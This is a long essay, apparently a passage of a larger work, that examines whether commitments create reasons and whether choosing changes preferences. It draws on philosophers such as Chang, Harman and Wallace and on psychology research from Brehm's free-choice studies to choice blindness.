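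This protects the verdict about what people should do, but it doesn't remove everything that makes bootstrapping objectionable. Chang grants that the Mafioso may have *more* reason to shoot than he would have had without willing it, and she says that having a reason is a fairly trivial matter. It seems less trivial in another of her examples. Jane and Jill both have violent husbands. Jane leaves hers, but Jill has committed to hers and stays. Chang thinks that Jill should leave too, but that she has less reason to leave than she would have had without the commitment, and that this may help to explain why she stays. But Jill's *belief* that her commitment gives her a reason could explain this equally well, even if she is wrong.

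Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, raises a different case. Another Jane has to choose between painting and banking, and her given reasons don't settle the matter. She then wills the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be a reason for banking. Banking isn't wrong in itself, so no given reason overrides the one she has created, and this spiteful reason decides her choice.

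In her earliest paper on the subject, Chang points out that willing a stranger's suffering may make an option worse. She could answer that Jane's spite changes the given reasons too, so that banking is no longer on a par with painting. But then she would need to explain which motives make an option worse, and her theory mostly leaves people free to choose what they commit to.

### Where the power would come from

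*Do We Have Normative Powers?* is half of a published exchange with the philosopher Victor Tadros. A *normative power* is a capacity to create reasons by willing, and promising is the usual example. According to Chang, Tadros suggests that deontic values, such as rights and duties, can explain these powers. Joseph Raz gives a related explanation, that people have a normative power because it is good, all things considered, that they have it. Someone who took this approach to Daniel might say that his commitment creates reasons because it is good for people to be able to shape their own lives.

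Chang answers that explanations of this kind make the new reasons too ordinary. A man who punches someone in the nose acquires a reason to make amends. He chose to throw the punch, but nobody would say he created the reason. If a value or principle gives Daniel a reason as soon as he commits, he has only triggered that reason, as the man did with his punch. Chang thinks this leaves out what is interesting about normative powers, which is that they make some reasons "up to us". She concludes that the will itself must be what makes the consideration a reason.

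The strength of this answer depends on whether people have the special freedom she wants to explain. A defender of the value-based approach can say that they don't, and that Daniel is free enough if he can choose which reasons to bring on himself. That approach might also make his commitment more durable, because the value of shaping his own life could still give it some support on days when his will is weak.

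### If the law career turns out badly

Suppose Daniel committed to the financial security of a legal career, and ten years later he is disappointed. How much his commitment still matters depends on what has gone wrong.

Perhaps Daniel's firm has failed and he can no longer earn a decent living as a lawyer. He willed a particular fact about law to be a reason, and that fact no longer holds, so presumably the reason has gone too. On Chang's theory, people commit to features of their options, so a commitment can't easily sustain a preference once the feature has disappeared. Daniel could commit again, this time to the thrill of arguing in court, but a new good would then support his preference.

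Perhaps law still pays well but is ruining his health, so that his given reasons now favour leaving. His commitment can't reverse this, so he should leave. But it may mean that he has less reason to leave than a colleague in the same position who only drifted into law.

The commitment makes the most difference when the disappointment is mild. An option can get slightly better or worse and remain on a par with another, which is a fact the small-improvement argument relies on. If the work is merely duller than Daniel expected, his given reasons may still leave law and philosophy on a par, and his will-based reason may then make staying what he has most reason to do. Without that will-based reason, he could just as reasonably leave.

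### Taking a commitment back

All of this assumes that Daniel is still committed. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that someone who commits to building a life with a man called George can undo the commitment "even in the next moment". She contrasts this with what decision theorists call *resolute choice*, in which an earlier decision binds a person later. So if Daniel stops putting himself behind the security of law, his will-based reason disappears, and on Chang's theory he does nothing wrong by stopping.

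Chang denies that this makes commitments too easy to leave. A committed person usually does things that lead others to rely on him, and he then has given reasons not to let them down. Daniel, for example, will have loans to repay and clients who depend on him. But these would give him reasons to stay even if he had drifted into law. Chang contrasts such cases with a teenager's commitment to a distant celebrity, which is very easy to end because the celebrity knows nothing about it. Without the loans and the clients, Daniel's commitment would be about as easy to end.

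Daniel also has a given reason not to keep changing his mind. Suppose he leaves a good law firm for philosophy, and then leaves philosophy for a slightly worse firm. Philosophy is on a par with both jobs, so each move looks reasonable by itself, yet he ends up worse off than where he started. Chang notices this danger and suggests that someone who has picked one option over another arguably has most reason to keep it when the alternative is a slightly worse version of the one he turned down. That gives Daniel a good reason to stay in philosophy after his first move, but he would have the same reason if he had made that move by tossing a coin.

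The ease of taking a commitment back also leads to Schaab's main criticism. He argues that something is a genuine reason only if a person can be at fault for ignoring it, and he doubts that Chang's theory allows for this. Suppose Daniel doesn't bother to turn up for his bar exam. If his reason to become a lawyer exists only because he wills it, we might say that he has stopped willing it and so no longer has a reason to ignore.

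Chang's work gives part of an answer. The man who is committed to his exercises may stay in bed one morning and still think he should have got up. He has failed to act on his commitment, but he has not withdrawn it. Chang also says that people who neglect a reason they have created are open to criticism, just as someone who invents a word makes a mistake if she misuses it, at least until she gives it a new meaning. So Daniel can be at fault for missing the exam. But he could have avoided the fault by withdrawing his commitment the night before, and it is strange that he could escape a real reason so easily.

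Schaab proposes that to commit is to hold oneself accountable. He borrows from Stephen Darwall, who argues that people can give one another reasons by making legitimate demands. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, the pain he causes is one reason for him to move, and her authority to demand that he move is another. Schaab thinks that a person who commits similarly makes a demand on himself and comes under an obligation to himself. Daniel would then owe it to himself to take the exam.

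This makes commitments firmer only if Daniel can't release himself whenever he likes. Chang mentions that Connie Rosati distinguishes people who break a promise to themselves to quit smoking from people who change their minds about whether to hold themselves to it. If Daniel is free to change his mind in this way, his obligation to himself may not keep him in law much longer than his will would have.

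Chang thinks that new desires naturally follow a commitment. Daniel may grow fond of legal work after committing to it, and the fondness might last after he has stopped willing anything about law to be a reason. He would then stay because he likes the work, not because of the reason he created.

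## Having a child: valuing a choice for the goods it brought about

If Daniel does grow fond of legal work, it may be because he now does it every day and has found out what is good about it. Choices often introduce people to things worth valuing. The choice to have a child goes further, because it creates somebody to love.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, describes a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects him throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. Had she waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit asks what is wrong with her decision, since it wasn't worse for her son, who would otherwise never have existed. He concludes that waiting would have been better because the later child would probably have had a better life.

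Parfit thinks that if she loves her son, that is enough to answer anyone who calls her irrational for not regretting her decision, all things considered. He allows that she should perhaps feel some moral regret, but he doesn't conclude that she ought to wish she had waited.

He doesn't say why she wanted a baby. Suppose she hoped it would keep her boyfriend, and he left before the birth. Ten years later, she knows that the good she hoped for is gone, but she is still glad she had the child. Her preference has outlasted her original reason for it, but the choice hasn't sustained it by itself, because she is glad to have her son.

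### Glad, but not right

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines the girl reasoning in advance that if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, so she should conceive now. The prediction is true, but Harman thinks the conclusion is false. Yet people often reason well in this way. Harman herself once stayed in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she could see that she would be glad of it the next day.

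Harman suggests that such reasoning rests on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. On this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and be no worse placed to judge. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. Beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same, so a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. Harman argues that preferences are different because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. At fourteen, the girl doesn't yet love any child of hers. Later she loves her son, which makes it reasonable for her to prefer that he exists, even if she has learned nothing that would have made conceiving a good idea.

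The girl's reasoning supports both conceiving at fourteen and waiting, because if she waits, she will have another child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and be glad of that too. Harman agrees that the reasoning must therefore contain a mistake, but thinks this doesn't show where the mistake is. The girl could still draw the weaker conclusion that either choice is reasonable, which Harman thinks is false because conceiving at fourteen is unreasonable.

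Asking which choice would make a woman gladder doesn't settle whether she should have a child. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely afford to support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. She would be more intensely glad of the fifth child than of her own prudence, because people feel less strongly about prudence than about love, but she still shouldn't have the child.

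Harman also defends a stronger conclusion, that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The young mother's case doesn't show this, because giving birth at fourteen was at least better for the child she actually has. Harman instead uses the case of parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later they love the person he has become, whose character his deafness has shaped, and they don't wish he had turned out utterly different. He would have existed either way, so Harman can say that the implant would have been better for everyone, including him. This depends on her claim that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear, which she admits is controversial.

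Harman argues that later gladness is a sign of a good choice only when the goodness of the choice explains the gladness, as it does with the paper. In some of her examples, something else explains it. A drug might make someone happy with terrible decisions, or an explorer might find misleading evidence that her expedition had succeeded. Gladness that comes from love for a particular person is perfectly reasonable, but it isn't a sign of a good choice either.

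Another of Harman's examples is harder to classify. In peacetime, a man who rather likes his own laziness and his habit of challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. He can predict that the army will make him tough and respectful, and that he will then approve of these traits. Harman denies that this gives him a good argument for joining. The mother can point to her son as what she is glad about, whereas the reservist can point only to traits that he didn't value before and now judges by standards the army gave him.

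### Does loving the child mean endorsing the choice?

Harman and Parfit say that the mother may reasonably prefer things as they are. R. Jay Wallace thinks her love commits her to that preference. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his 2013 book, Wallace describes *all-in regret* as an emotion that includes a settled preference that something in the past had been different. *Affirmation* involves the opposite preference. Both resemble intentions, because someone who regrets a decision in this way is committed to changing it if she could. Nobody can regret and affirm the same thing in these senses at once.

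Wallace then argues as follows:

1. The mother loves her son, and so affirms his existence.
2. He would not exist if she had not decided to conceive when she did.
3. So she is committed to affirming that decision, and cannot regret it.

He calls this spread from a loved thing to its necessary conditions the *affirmation dynamic*. It doesn't justify the decision after the fact. Thomas Nagel's review in the London Review of Books, *The View from Here*, gives the example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, and it crashes with no survivors. Your friend still shouldn't have broken his promise, even though you can't wish he had kept it.

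People can also be glad about something while regretting what led to it. A father may celebrate the firefighter who saved his children and still bitterly regret the carelessness that started the fire, because he would much rather there had been no fire and no rescue. Wallace calls such affirmation *conditional*. The mother's is *unconditional*, since she doesn't prefer a history in which she had no early pregnancy and no son.

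Unconditional affirmation extends to events long before the boy's birth. If his great-grandparents met in a refugee camp, he owes his existence to a war, and by the same reasoning his mother must affirm the war. Wallace accepts this and calls the result a modest form of nihilism.

Many readers will suspect that the argument contains a mistake. In *Regret and Affirmation*, Jones finds it in the step from affirming a person to affirming the history that produced him. Loving someone gives her reason to take joy in his existence, she argues, but no reason to feel the same fondness for the events that led to it. Some of the people she loves would not exist without the Irish potato famine, yet they could hardly complain that she loves them too little because she refuses to affirm the famine.

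Niko Kolodny has defended Wallace by appealing to the rule that anyone who intends an end must also intend whatever is necessary for it. Na'aman (2017), in *Can We Intend the Past?*, replies that the rule applies to intentions but not to wishes, and that nobody can intend what she knows to be impossible, such as changing the past. Na'aman says that most of the people he loves would not have existed without the Holocaust. He wishes with all his heart that it had not happened, but this wish doesn't commit him to preferring a history without them.

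In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace concedes that someone could coherently affirm a person they love while taking no stand on the conditions that produced that person, or even while wishing those conditions had not held. But he doesn't think people actually have these attitudes, and he observes that nearly everyone who writes about the young mother assumes she will be unable to regret her decision.

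That is evidence about the mother, but not much evidence about the war. Knowing her son, she would probably say that she would do it again. She would presumably not start a war to make sure he was born, and it would be odd to conclude from this that she didn't love him. This suggests Jones is right that affirming a person we love doesn't automatically extend to affirming whatever made that person possible.

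If Jones is right, the mother can love her son while deploring her decision to have him. If Wallace is right, she has to affirm the decision too, but only because her son's existence depends on it. On either view, if she values the decision at all, she values it because of him.

### Choices that change the chooser

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without going through it, and also changes her core preferences or her way of living. Parenthood is Paul's central example. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she concludes that people don't decide rationally if they choose to have a child, or to stay childless, because of what they think having a child would be like for them.

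Critics have mostly attacked the claim about ignorance. Someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling surely knows something about parenthood. Paul replies that such a person may already have gone through the transformation. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, adds that a rough idea is often enough. Prospective parents can listen to people like themselves, and they know that having a child won't be as bad as being boiled in oil. She also points out that the value of an experience doesn't depend only on how it feels.

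These replies make it more plausible that people can choose parenthood rationally, but they don't settle why parents come to value it. A new mother might have discovered something good that she couldn't see before, or her tastes might have changed to suit her situation. She would probably describe parenthood the same way in either case.

In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man she had heard about who faced this problem. He hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He had come to approve of preferences he once disapproved of, and Ullmann-Margalit wonders who is in a position to say whether he chose rightly. If he is happy because he loves his child, and dull company is just what comes with early bedtimes, then he has found a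 good and accepted a drawback he expected. But if he now thinks dullness is a fine quality in a man, his standards have changed.

In *Opting*, an earlier version of the paper, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) calls a big decision *opting* when it is likely to transform a person's beliefs and desires, she can't go back on it, and she knows both of these things. Afterwards she still measures her life against the one she turned down. Opting is difficult because she has to choose by her present beliefs and desires, while the person who lives with the result will judge it by others that she can't foresee.

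A person *drifts*, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, when she makes such a decision without noticing that it is big. She knows she is deciding something at each step, but the steps are small, and she can see only in retrospect that together they determined the course of her life. Chang uses the word differently, for taking an option without committing to it. Ullmann-Margalit mentions research on people who became locked into a career or marriage without ever definitely deciding on it, and on lawbreakers who never chose a life of crime.

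She also recommends small steps to make a big decision manageable. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him first. This seems sensible because she will learn a good deal about him, but it is a risky test because living with him may also change what she wants. By the time she decides whether to marry him, she may no longer have the preferences that made her unsure.

A person can drift in this sense without value drift. If the woman learns month by month that the man is kind and funny, she has good evidence for her growing attachment, even if she didn't plan it. Motherhood leaves less room for either kind of drifting because a woman can't try out having a child before committing to it, though years of looking after one may also change her values gradually.

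Chang divides transformative choices by what changes the person. In an *event-based* choice, the change comes from something that follows from the choice, as when an operation gave partial sight to Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years. In a *choice-based* one, it comes from the choosing itself. Chang's example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. Her decision may change who she is before anything else happens, which Chang explains by the will-based reasons that a commitment creates.

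The young mother looks like an event-based case, because she would presumably love her son just as much if she had become pregnant by accident. The surgeon would be a choice-based case only if she were already a different person on the day she decided, and would have been even if the fighting had then closed the airport and she had never left.

### What would count against the intellectualist

It seems an intellectualist can easily explain the mother's case. Her choice brought a good into the world and put her in a position to see it. She values the choice because of the good she now sees, and she still values it after her first reason has gone because this reason is better.

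The mother may agree that it would have been better to wait and still not wish she had, so her preference doesn't simply follow her judgement of which outcome is better. The intellectualist has to say that it follows her judgement of her son instead. But she would have loved Tommy just as much, so it is hard to believe that her son's merits explain why she prefers a world with him to one with Tommy. The best reply is that she knows her son and can't know Tommy, who never existed. That is reasonable, but it makes her preference depend heavily on which child she happened to have.

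Suppose researchers compared two groups of parents who had been equally keen on children beforehand and lived in similar circumstances, and found that those who had chosen to have a child valued their children more than those who had not. This would count more directly against the intellectualist reading, because it would suggest that choosing makes parents value their children more. If the groups were not matched in this way, the finding would show very little, since people who want children are more likely to choose to have them.

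The timing of the change would be stronger evidence. If couples valued parenthood more as soon as they had decided on it, before any pregnancy, a child could not explain the change. One would also have to rule out that they had learned something since deciding, since they might have spent the week reading about babies and noticing happy families. A couple who never managed to conceive would provide a further test. If they went on valuing their decision for its own sake, with no child or other benefit from it, the intellectualist would find it hard to identify a good they could be responding to.

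Parenthood is a poor source of such evidence because having a child changes so much else. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by asking people to rate ordinary objects, which the choice doesn't change, before and after choosing between them.

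## Brehm's free-choice experiment: whether choosing changes preference

The best-known experiment of this kind began as Jack Brehm's doctoral work at the University of Minnesota. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, describes how 225 female students took part in what they thought was market research. It went as follows:

1. Each woman inspected eight products worth about $15 to $30, such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. She rated the desirability of each on a scale from 1 to 8, taking into account how much she needed it.
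2. Brehm offered her one of two products as payment. He pretended that a schedule had paired them at random, but he had picked them using her ratings. She had rated one fairly high, and the other either nearly as high or about two to three points lower.
3. She chose one. Brehm put it in its box, tied the box with string and placed it with her belongings.
4. With the products out of sight, she rated all eight again.

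Before the second rating, each woman also read short reports on the good and bad points of four products. For about half of the women, these products included the two they had chosen between. The changes in the table are adjusted for the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle on a second rating.

| Type of choice | Chosen product | Rejected product | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no reports on the pair | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
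| Unequal, no reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close, with reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Unequal, with reports on the pair | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Psychologists call the figure in the last column the *spreading of alternatives*. It is the growth, from before a choice to after it, of the gap between the ratings of the chosen and the rejected option:

spread = (chosen − rejected, after) − (chosen − rejected, before)

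Another 30 women received a product as a gift without choosing it. After the same correction, their ratings of it had not changed, so merely owning a thing doesn't seem to explain the effect.

Much of the spread came from lower ratings of the rejected product. A woman who chose a toaster over a radio could widen the spread by liking the radio less, without liking the toaster any better. She would then be more likely to choose the toaster again, but it would be odd to say that choosing it had made her value it more.

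### Festinger's explanation

Brehm designed the experiment to test a theory of his supervisor, Leon Festinger. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger (1962) explains that two things a person knows are *dissonant* if they don't fit together psychologically, and that dissonance drives people to get rid of it, much as hunger drives them to eat.

A woman who chose a toaster over a radio knows that the radio would have given her music, which conflicts with having turned it down. She can't easily undo the decision, so she changes her opinion, deciding that the radio probably had poor reception and that the toaster will be very handy. The closer her original ratings of the two products were, the more reason she had to want the one she gave up, and the more she should adjust her ratings. Brehm's results went in this direction, but the difference between close and unequal choices was statistically significant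 only among the women who had read about the products they chose between.

Leibniz gave a similar account of stubborn people, who turn their attention away from anything that counts against their choice. An intellectualist can accept such an account too. The women were rating how useful the products would be to them, so if choosing changed anything, it changed their judgement, and any change in their preference may have followed from that judgement.

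Festinger also describes an experiment by Jon Jecker, in which high-school girls rated 12 hit records and chose one of two as a gift. All of them believed there was a slight chance of getting both. Girls who rated the records again before they knew the outcome showed almost no spreading, and the same was true of girls who got both records. Only those who got just the record they had chosen showed a large effect. If this is right, making a choice changes a preference only when the chooser loses something by it.

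Brehm considered a rival explanation, that people dislike being torn between two things and adjust their ratings to escape the conflict. By accident, he had offered 30 women two similar products, such as the toaster and the coffee-maker. On Festinger's theory, such a choice should create little dissonance, because the chosen product offers most of what the rejected one did. When the ratings were close, women choosing between similar products were more likely than the others to report conflict (88 against 63 per cent), but less likely to shift their ratings in favour of their choice (27 against 59 per cent). This favours Festinger's theory. However, only 11 women had a close choice between similar products, and the difference in rating shifts could easily be due to chance.

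Dissonance theory also predicts that people who argue against their own opinion will move towards what they said if they feel they did so freely. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, led an attempt to replicate this standard result in many laboratories, and it failed. However, a reanalysis of their data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, found a link between attitude change and how much choice participants felt they had. Even if the theory is wrong, choosing might change preferences in another way. The psychologist Daryl Bem, for example, proposed that people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose.

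### Spreading when nothing has changed

For half a century, researchers took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spreading can appear even when no one's preferences change.

Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for product A and 5 for product B. Ratings are never perfectly accurate, and when she first rates the products, she happens to give both a 6. She then chooses A because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings happen to match her true liking.

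| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True liking, throughout | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| First rating | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second rating | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Her ratings show a spread of 2, although she likes A and B exactly as much as she did before. The experimenter has learned something from her choice that her first ratings did not show.

One might expect such errors to cancel out over many people. They would if people chose at random. Had she picked B on a whim, the spread would have been −2, since her second ratings would have moved against her choice. But people mostly choose what they like more. If four in five people with these preferences choose A, the average spread is

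0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

If only half of them chose A, it would be zero.

Brehm's study is open to this objection. He left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower, and their first ratings were the most likely to misrepresent their preferences. He defends this in a footnote by saying that their ratings, if anything, also moved in favour of what they had chosen, but the artifact would produce that movement too. The gift group doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what those women would have chosen.

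Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. They assumed that ratings and choices both reflect people's preferences to some extent, and that ratings do so imperfectly. They concluded that the usual experiment must then produce positive spreading on average, even if preferences are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in the proof. They built a model that meets the assumptions but can produce negative spreading. They also proved that the conclusion holds when the two items' first ratings are equal, as in the example above.

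Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the old design is flawed, but they think its results remain informative because the flaw need not always bias the results in the same direction. This is a fair point about the theorem, but a weaker defense of the experiments, which often use pairs with equal or nearly equal ratings.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, demonstrated the problem with a computer simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences among 80 items and added random errors to their ratings and choices. When two items had received the same first rating, the chosen one tended to be rated higher than the other the second time. When one item was attractive and the other unattractive, their ratings hardly spread further apart, because the first ratings already showed which item the participant preferred. Brehm had predicted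 from dissonance that ratings would spread more after close choices, but the simulation produced the same pattern without any dissonance.

Jecker's results are harder to attribute to the artifact. The girls in all three of his groups made a choice, so all three groups should have shown it, but two showed no spreading. An experiment with modern controls could show whether this pattern holds up.

### Rating twice before choosing

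To isolate the effect of choosing, a researcher needs a comparison group that makes the same kind of choice, but only after giving its second ratings. Chen and Risen asked students to rank fifteen art prints by how much they would like to own them. Half of the students then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half, the comparison group, ranked all fifteen again before making that choice.

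The table gives the average number of places by which the chosen print rose, plus the number by which the rejected one fell.

| Experiment | Chose between rankings | Chose after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 80 students | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second, 100 students | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In both experiments, the students who chose last showed clear spreading. Choosing can't have caused it, because the print they later chose had already moved ahead of the other before they knew they would have to choose between the two.

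In the first experiment, the extra spreading among those who had already chosen was small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Risen wondered whether the choice had mattered too little to the students, who made twelve choices but would take home only one of the posters they had picked. In the second experiment, each student knew they would receive the print they chose. The extra spreading was larger but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

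Another solution is to make sure that people's choices can't reflect their preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations on a six-point scale. The researchers then told participants that two destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to pick the left or the right one. In fact, only strings of symbols appeared. Afterwards the screen displayed, say, Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked. Participants later rated the starred destinations slightly higher than before, and their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, a computer openly made the choice, and no ratings changed.

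This design avoids the artifact but creates another problem, because participants had been led to believe that their choices revealed unconscious preferences. Someone who thinks she picked Greece because she unconsciously prefers it has apparent evidence about her own tastes. A self-reinforcing choice has to work without new evidence, so hers may not count as one. Sharot and colleagues accept that Bem's theory could explain their results as well as Festinger's could.

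Izuma and Murayama describe a third method, in which participants never choose between two equally rated items. The experimenter pairs one with something the participant likes more, so that she will probably reject it, and the other with something she likes less. If the researchers drop the items involved whenever a participant chooses unexpectedly, the old bias returns, but the effect remained when they kept all the items. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) proposes further designs that use the symmetry of the experiment to avoid needing a control group.

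### The combined evidence

Researchers usually express the size of the effect as *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. Izuma and Murayama combined four early results that took the critique into account and got *d* = 0.26. An earlier analysis of studies without a correction found 0.61.

Many more corrected experiments followed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of *d* = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence of publication bias. Chen and Risen were right that the old method exaggerated the effect, but most of the corrected evidence suggests that choosing does change preferences, at least as measured by people's reports of how much they like things.

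### Choosing again instead of rating

People have nothing at stake when they say they like something, so economists would rather test whether people who have chosen something are more likely to choose it again. But these experiments can go wrong in the same way as those that use ratings.

Chen and Risen discuss one in which four-year-olds first chose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally. They then chose between the rejected sticker and the third one, and only 37 per cent took the rejected one. The experimenters had expected 50 per cent if the first choice made no difference. But suppose a child has slight preferences and chooses A over B. Three orders of preference are then possible:

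- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

B ranks above C in only one of the three orders. If the orders are equally likely, about 33 per cent of the children should choose B even if their preferences have not changed.

Arad (2012), in *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two procedures. Participants read descriptions of imaginary women who wanted to adopt a five-year-old orphan. One group chose the best candidate from A and B, then the best from A, B and C. The other chose from all three straight away. In the first group, 32.4 per cent picked C, compared with 46.7 per cent in the second.

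Arad attributes this large difference to the earlier choice. But participants had also had longer to think about A and B, and C might have been at a disadvantage simply because it was new to them. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by repeating their first answer.

Holden (2013), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, had participants compare the items directly and found no effect on preference after they chose an item they already thought more attractive. There was perhaps weak evidence of an effect after they chose between equally attractive items.

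Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran the most demanding test, with real money. One lottery, A, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32 per cent and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between A and a plainly worse lottery, such as one with only a 27 per cent chance of £4.70. Others first chose between A and a plainly better one. Anyone who wanted more money would therefore choose A in the first case and reject it in the second, whatever they thought about risk.

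Everyone then chose between A and a new lottery, B, which paid £3.70 with a probability of 38 per cent and £1.70 otherwise. Neither was plainly better. Participants went through eight such sets, and the experimenters paid out on one of their sixteen choices, picked at random. Among the 586 people who had never taken a plainly worse lottery, those who had chosen the A lotteries took them again an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for a third group who had never seen them before.

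The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one in the meta-analysis. Four of the eight final choices were so easy that nearly everyone took A, which left little room for change. In the four harder ones, having chosen A before made a difference of at most three percentage points, and the overall difference for hard choices was not statistically significant.

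### Why the results disagree

Besides involving money, the lotteries differed from the prints and holidays in that a participant who turned down a plainly worse lottery gave up nothing. Festinger's theory predicts hardly any dissonance in that case, and the girls in Jecker's experiment who gave up nothing didn't change their ratings either. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they tested the effect of mere choice, and that choices with a real trade-off might be different.

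Participants also knew exactly what each lottery offered, whereas few people know precisely how happy they would be in Thailand. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026), spreading is especially large when two options are close in value or when people are unsure how much the options are worth. Lee and Holyoak (2024) suggest that a hard choice makes people refine vague estimates of value, which would explain spreading without dissonance. The repetition experiments showed a similar contrast between uncertain and known rewards.

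Finally, a shift in preference too small to change many decisions may still show up in ratings. Ratings might also reflect a wish to appear consistent, which people are less likely to act on when money is at stake. Nobody has yet separated these explanations with an experiment that corrects for the artifact and gives people paid choices with a real trade-off between options of uncertain value. For now, the lottery results are strong evidence against the idea that *every* choice reinforces itself, but only weak evidence against the idea that difficult ones do.

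This counts against King's theory of election. He could reply that taking the plainly better lottery is hardly an election, since the payoffs alone determine the choice.

### How much a choice adds, and to what

In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the difference of one place in the ranking corresponds to *d* = 0.38, close to the average in the meta-analysis. A typical effect is therefore roughly equivalent to the chosen print moving up half a place out of fifteen and the rejected one moving down half a place. The equivalent change in ratings depends on how much people's results vary. If the standard deviation is one point on a ten-point scale, two items that both started at 6 would end up at about 6.2 and 5.8. Sharot and colleagues found an even smaller change, with starred destinations rising by roughly a tenth of a point on their six-point scale.

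A shift like that could decide the next choice someone makes between two things she likes equally, but King's defence of free will needed a much larger bonus.

The extra liking also adds to whatever already made the thing attractive. Brehm's toaster still worked after the choice, and the art prints looked the same. A woman who rates her toaster at 6.2 would presumably have rated it at about 6 without choosing it, so nearly all of her rating depends on what the toaster can do. To test whether the other 0.2 could last without the toaster's usefulness, an experimenter would have to let her choose the toaster, show her that it was broken beyond repair, and compare her with someone given the same broken toaster without choosing it.

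## Choice blindness: liking what one wrongly believes one chose

People usually choose what they already like, so it is hard to tell how much choosing a thing adds to their liking for it. To get around this, psychologists at Lund University let people choose one of two things, used a card trick to secretly hand them the other, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people don't notice the switch, and they readily give reasons for preferring the thing they turned down. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

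### The switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether people keep a preference they have been tricked into defending. Forty people, mostly students, looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experiment went as follows:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs for four seconds and laid them face down. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive.
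2. For six of the pairs, participants picked up the photograph they had pointed to and explained their choice. In three of these six, the experimenter had used a hidden second card, so that they picked up the face they had rejected.
3. They rated that face for attractiveness from 1 to 10, and then the other one.
4. After all 15 pairs, they chose between the same faces again, with no tricks and no explanations.
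5. Finally, they rated every face separately, in random order.

Participants noticed 11 per cent of the 120 switches at once and another 9 per cent when they rated the second face. For another 13 per cent, they said only at the end that something had seemed odd. They therefore missed at least two thirds of the switches. The table includes the switches they noticed.

| | Received the face they chose | Received the face they rejected |
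|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice the second time | 93% | 57% |
| Lead of the original choice, first rating | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Lead of the original choice, final rating | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a man points to Anna's photograph and unknowingly picks up Beth's. Just after explaining his choice, he will typically rate Beth a little above Anna. If he never notices the switch, he has a 56 per cent chance of choosing Beth when he sees the pair again. By the end, he rates the two women almost equally. Johansson and colleagues describe this as a complete reversal, but the later measures suggest that the switch mostly erased the old preference and did not create an equally strong new one.

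The effect is still large, though probably less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the tests treat 240 trials from only 40 people as independent. Participants probably did not see through the trick and play along. In a related experiment, people's pupils widened when they noticed a switch, but not when they seemed to miss it.

### How close this comes to the pure case

Participants' ratings moved towards Beth even though they had first preferred Anna, so this result is not open to the objection made to Brehm's experiment, that a choice reveals what people already liked. Johansson and colleagues also sorted the trials by whether participants had received the left or the right photograph, regardless of which they had chosen, and found that participants later preferred the one they had received.

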